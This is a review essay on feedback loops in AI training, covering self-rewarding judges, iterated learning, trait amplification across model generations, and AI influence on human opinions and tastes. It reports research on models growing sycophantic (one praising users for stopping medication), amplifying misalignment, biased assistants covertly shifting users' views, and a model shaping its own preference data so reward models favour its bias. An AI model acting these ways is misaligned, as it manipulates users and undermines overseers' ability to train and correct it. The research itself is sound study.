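In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran three models in a loop for ten rounds: a challenger that writes difficult tasks, a solver that answers them, and a judge that scores the answers. When they froze the judge, the solver improved for about three rounds and then stopped, which they attribute to the judge no longer being able to tell the solver's better answers from its worse ones. When they retrained the judge in every round, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 solver kept improving through round ten. It finished 1.7 points ahead of the frozen-judge version on benchmarks with checkable answers and 4.4 points ahead on open-ended ones. Two earlier methods without a trained judge peaked in the second round and then declined.

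However, Chu and colleagues retrained the judge on two kinds of preference pairs rather than on its own scores. In the first, the solver's answer is always labeled better than the challenger's, because only the solver has been trained to answer questions. In the second, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is always labeled better than the solver's answer to the whole task at once. As with the Qwen3 pairs used for Olmo 3, the label depends on how the answers were produced, so the judge's mistakes can't directly corrupt it.

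Such labels can still be wrong. Chu and colleagues checked them with Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed with 87.9% of the solver-over-challenger labels in the first round and about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. It agreed with only 21.1% of the subtask labels in the first round, but with more than half from the fourth round and 70–80% toward the end. The loop evidently kept working despite many bad labels early on. It also had a head start, because the judge began as a reward model already trained on a large collection of preferences. The "zero data" in the method's full name refers only to data added after that point.

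Retraining also works when the labels come from a stable outside source. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a large, fixed reward model as a stand-in for human labelers. In each of four rounds, it labeled answers from the latest version of the model being trained (the student), a much smaller reward model learned from the labels, and the student trained on the smaller model's scores. The smaller model came to match the larger one more closely, though the student's gains shrank after the third round for most variants. Keeping the labels from every round worked far better than using only the newest ones. Students that continued from the previous round's student often failed to recover from an early mistake. Restarting the student each round was safer but limited how far it could improve.

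Other designs keep part of the standard fixed or control when it changes. *EvoLM* (2026) trains the student together with a model that writes the grading criteria, but freezes the judge that applies them. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) has an agent reward itself, and stabilizes training by introducing this reward in stages and later reducing it. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a system called VeriFine that revises the judge's rubric when the student stops improving and has human experts settle disagreements. On data about driving decisions, this raised the judge's correlation with human ratings from 0.55 to 0.85. The judge can therefore improve along with the student, but the clearest successes relied on corrections from a source other than the judge's own verdicts.

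### Iterated learning and the pull of the prior

Research on how languages evolve includes a theory of a similar loop, called iterated learning, which suggests what would happen without such correction. Each learner studies examples and then produces new ones for the next learner. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) builds on a theorem by Griffiths and Kalish (2007): if every learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the beliefs in the chain converge to the learners' prior, meaning what they were inclined to believe before seeing any examples.

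Suppose every learner starts out 60% inclined to think that A is the right style and 40% inclined toward B. Someone who believes in A writes in style A 90% of the time, and someone who believes in B does so 10% of the time. A learner who reads a single text in style A then adopts A with probability

0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 93%

After a text in style B, a learner has a 14% chance of adopting A. If the first teacher believes in B, the first learner has a 22% chance of adopting A, the fifth 54% and the tenth 59%. The probability settles at 60%, which is the prior, and the first teacher's influence disappears. Chazelle and Wang write in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) that later learners "will be taught nothing they don't already know". They also prove that slowly lengthening the lessons with each generation can preserve the original language.

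In this example, the bias never grows beyond the prior, but it can if learners always adopt the likelier belief instead of choosing in proportion to the probabilities. A learner whose prior favored A by more than 9 to 1 would then pick A whatever it read. Simulations with neural networks show that weak biases can grow. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a chain of 300 generations of small networks that learned invented words for quantities. Words like "at least three", which remain true when more items are added, were slightly easier for the networks to learn than words like "an even number of". The chain started from random meanings and came to produce words of the easier kind.

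Guo and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them. Rare forms disappeared first. Irregular English verb forms fell by 43%. "Wrung" gave way to "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived all ten. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

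The most informative measure was how consistently similar meanings came with similar sentence structures. For Llama 2, it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations and then fell to 0.31. When the starting text was artificial and already very regular, it fell from 0.52 to 0.33, ending at nearly the same value. The theory predicts this if the learner's prior, rather than the starting data, determines the final value.

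Selecting passages changed the final score only when the selection was informed. The score was 0.33 when a random 70% of the passages were kept, and 0.48 when the 70% kept were those that a larger Llama model rated best at conveying information. That larger model never changed, so the experiment shows the value of a stable judge but did not test a judge that learns from the loop. Guo and colleagues also measured grammar, not values, and they describe the match between fine-tuning and Bayesian learning as an analogy, not a mathematical equivalence.

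If the analogy extends to values, repeated training would pull a model toward its base model's leanings, such as the preference for words about agency in Llama-based reward models. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) makes the related argument that machine-generated text is slowly shaped to suit models' preferences instead of people's. These results show only that the loop favors a base model's leanings, whether they are good or bad.

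### What the guarantee for self-rewarding covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more optimistic theory, proving that repeated rounds can succeed where a single round would fail. What counts as success depends on the reward, which is the log of the probability that the current model gives to its own answer, so answers that are already more likely earn more reward.

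Substituting this reward into the formula for the ideal student gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

With β at 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a model asked about a medicine answers "safe" 55% of the time and "unsafe" 45% of the time. The probability of "safe" rises to 60% after one round, 83% after three and 99.8% after five, whether or not the medicine is safe. With a frozen judge that had the same initial preference, it would reach only 77% after five rounds. Retraining the judge with the model doubles the preference each round, on the log-odds scale, because each round's more confident model sets the next round's reward.

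The theorem limits how often the final model gives its own favorite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

where n is the number of samples in each round and T is the number of rounds. κ₀ measures how unsure the starting model is, as the average of 1 divided by the probability of its favorite answer. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with more rounds, so an unsure starting model can still become confident.

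The proof assumes that the model can represent the ideal solution, that its most likely answer has probability at least c for every prompt in every round, and that this answer leads the runner-up by a margin γ on the log scale. The second assumption is demanding for long answers. If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability below one in a billion, and the limit is then almost uninformative unless each round uses roughly a billion samples.

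The theorem doesn't support Fu and colleagues' suggestion that the result is a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, because "favorite" means the model's favorite, and a confident mistake counts as a success. They acknowledge elsewhere that the early rounds do not aim to fit any external preference. Making a model more decisive helps when its most common answer is usually right, as it may be on math problems where the wrong answers are scattered. The reward also differs from the one Yuan and colleagues used, which came from written grading criteria, so the theorem explains their results only by analogy.

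### Seven traits over many generations

The two theories suggest that a loop may settle at a model's existing leanings or exaggerate them. The broadest test so far, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), found that exaggeration is not the usual outcome. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) The researchers gave models one of seven traits, then repeatedly trained new models on the previous model's output. The traits were misalignment, sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, a mystical "bliss", superstitious optimism, and pessimism about Nvidia's shares.

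GPT-4o-mini rated each model's answers to 12 everyday questions, giving separate scores from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait and for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the trait rose at least 15 points above its starting strength in the fourth cycle or later. They used three training methods: supervised fine-tuning on chat answers, supervised training on free-form documents, and DPO.

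Document training most closely resembles pre-training on web text that contains model output. Amplification occurred in only 12 of 270 trials with three of the traits and four Qwen3 and Llama models: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In the examples the researchers examined most closely, the trait grew when each generation trained on 30 documents but persisted or faded with 50.

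Fine-tuning on chat answers was just as erratic. Superstitious optimism grew in a run that began with 24 examples of the trait but nearly vanished in one that began with 26. With hundreds of samples per generation, bliss persisted without growing, for 20 cycles in one set of runs.

Roe and colleagues repeated the cases of amplification with new random seeds to see whether they were due to chance. When they reused the same starting model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 reruns, most of which involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the starting model, the trait grew in 1 of 170. The second figure may understate how often amplification occurs, because the retrained starting models often failed to acquire the trait and so had little to amplify.

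### Why restarting matters

DPO was the exception. In each cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. This setup imitates users who always prefer the newest version. When each student continued from the latest model, superstitious optimism and bliss grew reliably over a wide range of settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. When each student restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stayed level. They grew in only one case, which combined an unusually aggressive training schedule with a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

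The difference follows from how DPO works. The pairs push the student toward the latest model's style and away from the original's. A student that starts as a copy of the latest model already has that style, so the same push moves it further in that direction. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it measures distance only from the latest model. A restarted student is trained only once, starting from the original model, and the penalty limits how far it moves from that model.

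When Roe and colleagues kept training one model on its own documents without restarting, they found no significant amplification of the trait. A model that copies itself perfectly keeps the trait at its old strength, and an imperfect copy often weakens it. The steady growth came from combining continued training with a preference that always pointed in the same direction.

Instead of a judge, the experiment used a rule that always counted the latest model's answers as better, however extreme they became. Real judges may be less consistent. Users might stop preferring a model that answered every question with talk of fate, though milder traits may never provoke such resistance. Increasing length could be one such trait, since Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models, also each trained from the previous one with DPO, gave longer and longer answers. The result shows what would happen if the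 standard kept moving with the model, but not how often it does. The training sets were also tiny, with no more than 160 pairs per cycle in the main DPO experiments, so production training could behave differently.

Amplification often damaged the model. The most superstitious fine-tuned model answered almost entirely in emojis, and hopeless ones repeated the same apology over and over. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, since a developer would notice a broken model and not release it. The deterrent is weaker under DPO, where coherence scores often stayed fairly high while sentences became shorter and more repetitive. It also looks weak for sycophancy, since some fine-tuned models that became more sycophantic remained fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication. A developer who relied on incoherence as a warning would probably miss the traits that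 users like most.

### When the biased answers are also the better ones

A trait can also grow when every preference label is correct. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied a model whose biased answers were generally more helpful than its unbiased ones. Both people and a model judge usually preferred a biased answer because it was better. The labels recorded which answer was preferred but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the bias along with the quality, and reinforcement learning then made almost all of the model's answers biased. The researchers found increases in several categories of bias, including brand promotion and political propaganda.

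The model shaped its own preference data by writing the answers, which determined which qualities appeared together in them. It could do this without intending to, without knowing it was being trained, and without a biased judge. Hahm and colleagues tried independent reward models that preferred the unbiased version when two answers were otherwise alike. In practice, these reward models still favored the biased answers because those were better in other ways. When the researchers made the biased and unbiased answers about equally good, selection no longer increased the bias.

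Retraining the reward model helped, but slowly. After the first rounds, nearly all of the student's answers contained the bias, so new preference pairs usually compared one biased answer with another. The preferred answer was no longer more likely to be the biased one, and the reward model gradually lost its evidence that the bias was desirable. By the fifth round, both the bias and the quality of the answers grew much more slowly. Three reward models designed to resist exploitation did no better, since those that slowed the bias also limited quality.

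Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between bias and quality into their model, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. Their students also restarted from the initial model in each round. A student that continued from the previous round's student would start with the bias already established, and preference pairs in which both answers are biased would do little to remove it.

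## How AI output changes people's opinions and tastes

A developer who distrusts model judges can ask people instead, but their answers give an independent standard only if reading model output hasn't changed what they would choose. Researchers have looked for changes in people's word use, opinions, confidence and sense of what is good. A change in what people consider good alters preference labels directly. Changed opinions matter when the two answers being compared express different opinions, and changed confidence matters when annotators record how strongly they prefer one answer. Lasting changes in people matter more to the training loop than changes in what they write while a model is helping them.

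### Changed text without a changed writer

Text written with an AI assistant is weak evidence of what the person using it thinks. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed it only 23% of the time, and usually slightly. Some probably agreed with the paragraph, and others may not have cared enough to fix it.

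Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a model. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among people who let the model write much of the text. But these people chose to rely on it that heavily, so they may have differed from the rest to begin with. They were also more likely to say the essay wasn't in their own voice, which suggests they hadn't adopted its neutral position.

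In the same study, the researchers also had models revise 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the writers themselves can't have changed. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models changed the meaning. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A Claude model dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

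### Chatbot words in human speech

Unscripted speech is a better test because people can't paste a chatbot's wording into a live conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts, and they have since extended their data to April 2026. They kept 824,634 episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous. For each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often, they estimated how common it would have been without ChatGPT, using other words whose popularity had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

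In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. The effect disappeared when the analysis used false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT, so the words were probably not already becoming more common.

A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), had less clear results. It compared word use before and after 2022 in 22 million words from 17 podcasts. Twenty words associated with chatbots became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms hardly changed. But only five of the 20 rose by a statistically significant amount, and "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the overall rise.

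Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the last six months of Yakura and colleagues' data, it was 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a general sample. By then the word had become known as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed above their expected levels.

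Podcasts can't show how an individual speaker picked up a word, so the team also ran an experiment with 496 people. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud for a future human player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The chatbot was gone and the pictures were new, so the participants themselves had changed, but the researchers followed the change only to the end of the session. The effect was about as large as the one people have on each other's vocabulary in similar experiments.

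Longer studies have looked at ideas instead of words. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students through a seven-day experiment and surveyed them again 30 days later. Students who had used ChatGPT lost their creative advantage once they worked without it, but their ideas remained more alike. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also reports that ideas were less varied both while people used strategies a model had suggested and afterward. A month is a long follow-up for this field, but 61 students are too few to show how common the effect is.

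### Opinions after writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, measured separately how AI suggestions changed what people wrote and what they thought. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

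The assistant shifted the opinions in the posts by about half a standard deviation. In a survey afterward, participants' own opinions had shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Among those who had an assistant that favored social media, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. Anyone who judged participants' opinions from their posts would therefore have thought the change was more than twice as large as it was.

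The posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing also shifted, so haste doesn't fully explain the result. Posts leaned toward the assistant's view from the first sentence, which suggests that it didn't persuade people gradually. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that some participants may have inferred their opinion from what they had just written. But they asked about participants' earlier views only at the end of the study, and the assistant had influenced those answers too.

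A larger study by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others (2026) fixed this problem. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in the first of the study's two experiments. On a five-point scale, those who wrote with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

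In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who received the assistant's suggestions moved toward its position, while the control group's did not. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

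Measuring opinions in advance makes this good evidence that the person changed. But the study covered only short-term effects, so the opinions may have drifted back within days. Both studies also used deliberately one-sided assistants. An ordinary assistant that offers arguments for both sides would probably move people less, or perhaps toward neutrality.

Models can also correct mistaken opinions. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans who disagreed with mainstream economists on a policy question discussed it with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read that its training data favored the opposing political party. Warnings may work better here than with autocomplete because people in an open debate know the other side is trying to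 persuade them.

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had endorsed by about 20%, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. If these people later label answers about that theory, their labels will be partly influenced by a model but also more accurate.

### Learning a classifier's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the experiment most like preference labeling. Fifty people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

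A new set of 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces and saw the classifier's answer after giving each of their own. They chose "sad" 50% of the time before they had seen any of the classifier's answers, and 61% of the time by the last block of trials. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the classifier's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its bias rather than copying its individual answers.

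Participants did not become more biased when the verdicts came from other people instead of the classifier. This was partly because the human verdicts were less biased to start with, and partly because participants gave more weight to verdicts they believed came from AI. The share of "sad" answers reached only 55% both when the researchers presented the classifier as a person and when they presented people as AI.

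The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. It reproduced a 3-point bias toward "sad" exactly when the labels were otherwise accurate. It predicted "sad" every time when the labels were random with the same bias, since that was the best guess. Preference labels are often inconsistent too, but a reward model can represent a 53% preference as a small difference in reward, which the student's training may then exaggerate.

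Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the classifier on the second group's answers, so they tested each half of the loop but not repeated passes through it. They also say further research must establish how long the learned bias lasts. People's small initial bias disappeared with practice before they interacted with the classifier, so the bias they learned from it might fade too.

In one experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a display were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while working with a biased one increased their rightward bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

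Another experiment, with 100 people, used a real image generator, Stable Diffusion. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after seeing these pictures. They picked the White man 32% of the time before and 38% after. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead picked him 28% of the time before and 27% after.

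### Does exposure change taste?

Many studies find that people like AI work, but this doesn't show that AI has changed their taste. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that viewers preferred AI images to similar human paintings when neither had a label. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred expert human prose to prose from a model that was only prompted. General readers already rated the model's writing quality higher. After the researchers fine-tuned models on authors' complete works, both groups favored the AI text, with predicted win rates for quality of 58% among trained readers and 70% among general readers. The models changed between the two comparisons, which can explain the result without any change in readers' taste.

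People who oppose AI art may still like an AI picture if they think a human made it. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen (2026) analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged which of 50 pictures were human-made and named a favorite. Of those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favorite, compared with 60% of its strongest supporters. People tended to believe that their favorite was human-made, whether or not it was. Someone could therefore come to like the look of AI pictures while still rejecting anything labeled as AI.

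To show that exposure changes taste, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see AI work or human work for some time and then compare their blind choices. *Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting* showed each picture to each viewer only once, and calls for studies of repeated exposure. The direction of any effect is hard to predict, because research on photographs and other images, reviewed in *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, has found that repetition can increase liking but can also gradually reduce it. In their model of co-evolving preferences, Wei and colleagues assume that users' tastes move toward a model's output, but the experiments they cite in support concern writing and opinions.

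The last part of the "mug" and "cup" experiment is the closest thing to a direct test. When participants had to choose between two words for an object, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Their choices had the same form as preference labels, and because participants were randomly assigned, the difference was caused by the chatbot. However, a choice between two synonyms is a very minor matter of taste, and the experiment ended minutes after the game.

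Flattery may also affect what people approve of. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues. In that study, sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, but it also made them trust and prefer the AI more. A thumbs-up from such a user would reward the model for harming the user's judgment. But people may have liked flattery all along, so the study doesn't establish that their taste changed.

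### Borrowed confidence

A person can also take on a model's confidence without gaining any of its ability. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict strangers' incomes in 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, then 40 more alone. Participants' confidence moved toward the AI's while they worked with it and stayed closer to it in the final 40 cases, though the study showed this lasting effect only within the same experiment.

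The alignment was weaker when participants learned immediately whether each answer was right. Annotators who compare essays or advice rarely get such feedback, so the effect may be stronger for them. If they rate how strongly they prefer an answer, a model's unfounded certainty could make a weak preference look strong. However, participants in the experiment made income predictions and did not label preferences.

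### From individuals to populations

The experiments show that brief contact with a model can move a person's word choice, stated opinions, simple judgments and confidence toward the model's, and that some of these shifts persist after the model's help ends. Except for the month-long study of ideas and the study on correcting conspiracy beliefs, nearly all the experiments measured effects only within the same session. The effect on taste is still largely inferred, even for individuals.

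The podcast data are direct evidence of a population-level change in vocabulary, but only among English-speaking hosts and guests. Claims about public opinion extrapolate from effects on individuals. Mor Naaman, a co-author of both autocomplete studies, told Science News that flipping an election takes only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". In the 2023 experiment, the favorable assistant raised approval of social media by 10 percentage points. If a tenth of a population used such an assistant, overall approval would rise by one point, provided that the effect lasted and was not offset by other influences, such as friends, the news and assistants with different leanings.

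*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) makes the much stronger claim that repeated influence in both directions will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs. Short experiments on individuals can't establish this, and one reason not to assume it is that people dropped the word "delve" after it became associated with chatbots. But people can only resist in this way if they notice the influence, and most participants in these experiments did not.

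## Collecting changed preferences as new training data

People who use a chatbot can adopt some of its vocabulary, opinions and confidence, at least for a while. This influence becomes circular when a developer collects users' judgments and trains the next model on them as if earlier models had not shaped them.

Suppose a chatbot tends to describe a disputed diet as safe. Some users come to agree, and when the company later asks them to choose between two answers, they pick the one that calls the diet safe. The developer treats these choices as new evidence of what people think, and the next model describes the diet as safe more firmly. But part of that evidence comes from the first model's influence on users, so their agreement with the model supports its claim less than it would if they had formed their views independently.

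Developers can collect evidence of users' preferences without asking for ratings. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper on personalizing chatbots, cites earlier work that uses corrections and revision requests from ordinary conversations as training data. A correction seems to be direct evidence of what a user wants, but users will stop correcting a model's habits once they get used to them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

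The feared result is lock-in, where one set of beliefs or values has become dominant and hard to reverse. Qiu and colleagues modeled mathematically how the loop between people and language models could lock in false beliefs.

In their model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number, such as the average effect of a drug. Each keeps taking noisy measurements and averages them to get a private estimate. Each also holds a combined belief, which adds in what they have heard from others. Users hear only from the AI, which hears from all of them.

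Confidence here means precision, or 1 divided by the variance of a belief. At each step, it changes according to

new confidence = confidence from own measurements + trust × confidence stated by others

and the combined belief is the average of the estimates, weighted by these amounts. The AI's trust in each user is λ₁, and each user's trust in the AI is λ₂. Trust of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value, and trust of 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it.

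This would be the right way to combine independent evidence, but the AI's belief already includes what the user told it earlier. When she treats that belief as new evidence, she counts her own measurements twice. She then reports her higher confidence to the AI, which makes the same mistake.

Each round trip multiplies the confidence that returns to the users by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, because N − 1 users each contribute a share λ₁ and each user then accepts a share λ₂ of the total. If this product is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, new measurements dominate, and beliefs approach the truth. If it is above 1, the echoed confidence grows exponentially, while the confidence from new measurements grows only linearly. Later evidence then barely changes beliefs, which stay near whatever the early measurements suggested.

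With 100 users (N = 101), the threshold is reached when trust is 0.1 on each side, because the product 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 equals 1. If trust is 0.2 on each side, the product is 4, and five round trips multiply the original confidence by 1,024. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the product. At 0.9, beliefs converged to the truth. At 1.0, beliefs still moved toward the truth but became overconfident. At 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

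### How much the theorem proves

The theorem appears to contain a notation error. As printed, its conclusion is that users' private estimates never reach the truth. That can't be right, because a private estimate is an average of only a person's own independent measurements, so it approaches the truth whatever the AI does. The proof in the appendix uses the combined beliefs instead, and the conclusion makes sense for those. This matters for anyone collecting data because, in this model, people still have the right answer in their own evidence but report a belief that the loop has distorted.

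The final belief is also "false" only in a weak sense. The proof shows that it has no chance of being exactly right, but it could be very close. With 100 users, independent errors in the early measurements would largely cancel, but a mistake that most people shared at the start would remain, and later evidence that might have corrected it would have almost no effect.

Qiu and colleagues call the threshold relatively weak, but whether it is depends on how trust changes with group size. They acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less. If the AI averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Lock-in is also harder under this formula with a personal assistant that learns from only one user, because λ₁ or λ₂ must exceed 1.

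The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users, such as from verifiable rewards. Qiu and colleagues say that how these interact with the loop is an open question, so the theorem shows how lock-in could happen without proving that it must.

### A simulated population

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with opinions in plain language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with views on a debate taken from Reddit, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that based its view on the group's opinions. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their views.

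Another model rated each view on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. On all four topics, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9, and this held across eight runs with different topics or starting opinions. In a run about whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court earlier, opinions started in two groups and had nearly merged after 200 rounds.

The instructions made convergence likely. They described the authority as an expert, limited each view to fewer than ten words, and required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. This made it hard for anyone who began with a middle position to keep it. The runs show that a loop can produce agreement among language models given these instructions. Comparing them with runs in which the authority ignored the group's opinions would show how much of that agreement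 came from the loop.

### Diversity in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models on another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts mentioned in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity is based on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. It runs from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

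Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some increases may come from people finding more uses for the models. Diversity tended to rise with use among light users and fall among heavy ones, though people who found the model unhelpful may have stopped using it.

The more direct test was whether the trend in diversity changed when the website switched to a new version of a model. If the new version had learned from recent human data, and this tightened the loop, the trend should bend downward at that date. On the main measure, it did at all three switches. For the last GPT-3.5 Turbo switch, most of the other measures were inconclusive, and one suggested an upward bend. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions arrived, but only two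 results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

A sudden bend rules out gradual causes, but not other changes that happened around the same time. Users may have moved certain tasks from one model to another, and the GPT-4 data has a four-month gap. A new version may also answer differently, which would change what people ask next even if it had learned nothing from users. Qiu and colleagues controlled for some of these factors in their analysis of heavy users and describe their findings as early-stage evidence.

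Even a clear drop would show only that models affect what people write, which is half of the loop. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether these users' messages, or similar ones, changed the later models. Diversity of concepts is also a poor measure of diversity of belief, since a thousand people who all ask about immigration may disagree completely about it. And if people do come to agree, they may be agreeing on something true.

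### When tastes move with the model

Lock-in can lead to a wrong answer about a drug, but a question of taste may have no correct answer. Wei and colleagues study questions of taste by letting users' preferences change along with the model whose outputs they select from. They describe each output x by a list of features, φ(x), and users' tastes by a matching list of weights, w. The reward for an output, w · φ(x), is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

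With many candidates, the selection rule given earlier for a fixed judge becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × exp(τ × wₜ · φ(x)) / Mₜ

where τ sets how consistently users choose the output with the higher reward, and Mₜ is the same scaling factor as before. The difference is that w now changes too. After each generation, users' tastes move toward the average features of the new model's output, φ̄:

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) × wₜ + β × φ̄ₜ₊₁

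A β of 0 leaves tastes fixed, and a β of 1 replaces them entirely.

Suppose a model starts by writing in style A 90% of the time, although people prefer style B 55% of the time. With τ set to 1, the table compares fixed tastes with tastes that move a tenth of the way toward the model's output each generation. The tenth is only an illustration, because no experiment has measured the real figure.

| Generation | Share of A, fixed tastes | Share of A, changing tastes | How often people prefer A, changing tastes |
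|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| 3 | 83% | 87% | 51% |
| 10 | 55% | 97% | 62% |
| 20 | 14% | over 99.9% | 69% |

The outcome depends on how fast the model adapts to people's tastes compared with how fast those tastes shift toward the model's output. If tastes are fixed, people's preference for B slowly overcomes the model's tendency to produce A. If tastes change, people get used to A before their choices have made B common, and from then on they select for A. B would still become common if tastes moved only a hundredth of the way toward the model's output in each generation.

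Wei and colleagues prove that, without outside data, any possible output can become an end state, in which the model produces nothing else and users' tastes match it. An output with a large enough early advantage takes over. Their proof covers only cases where nearly all the model's output is already of one kind and users' tastes are already close to it, so it doesn't establish which output takes over from a more even start. With enough reference data mixed in, every starting point leads to the same end state.

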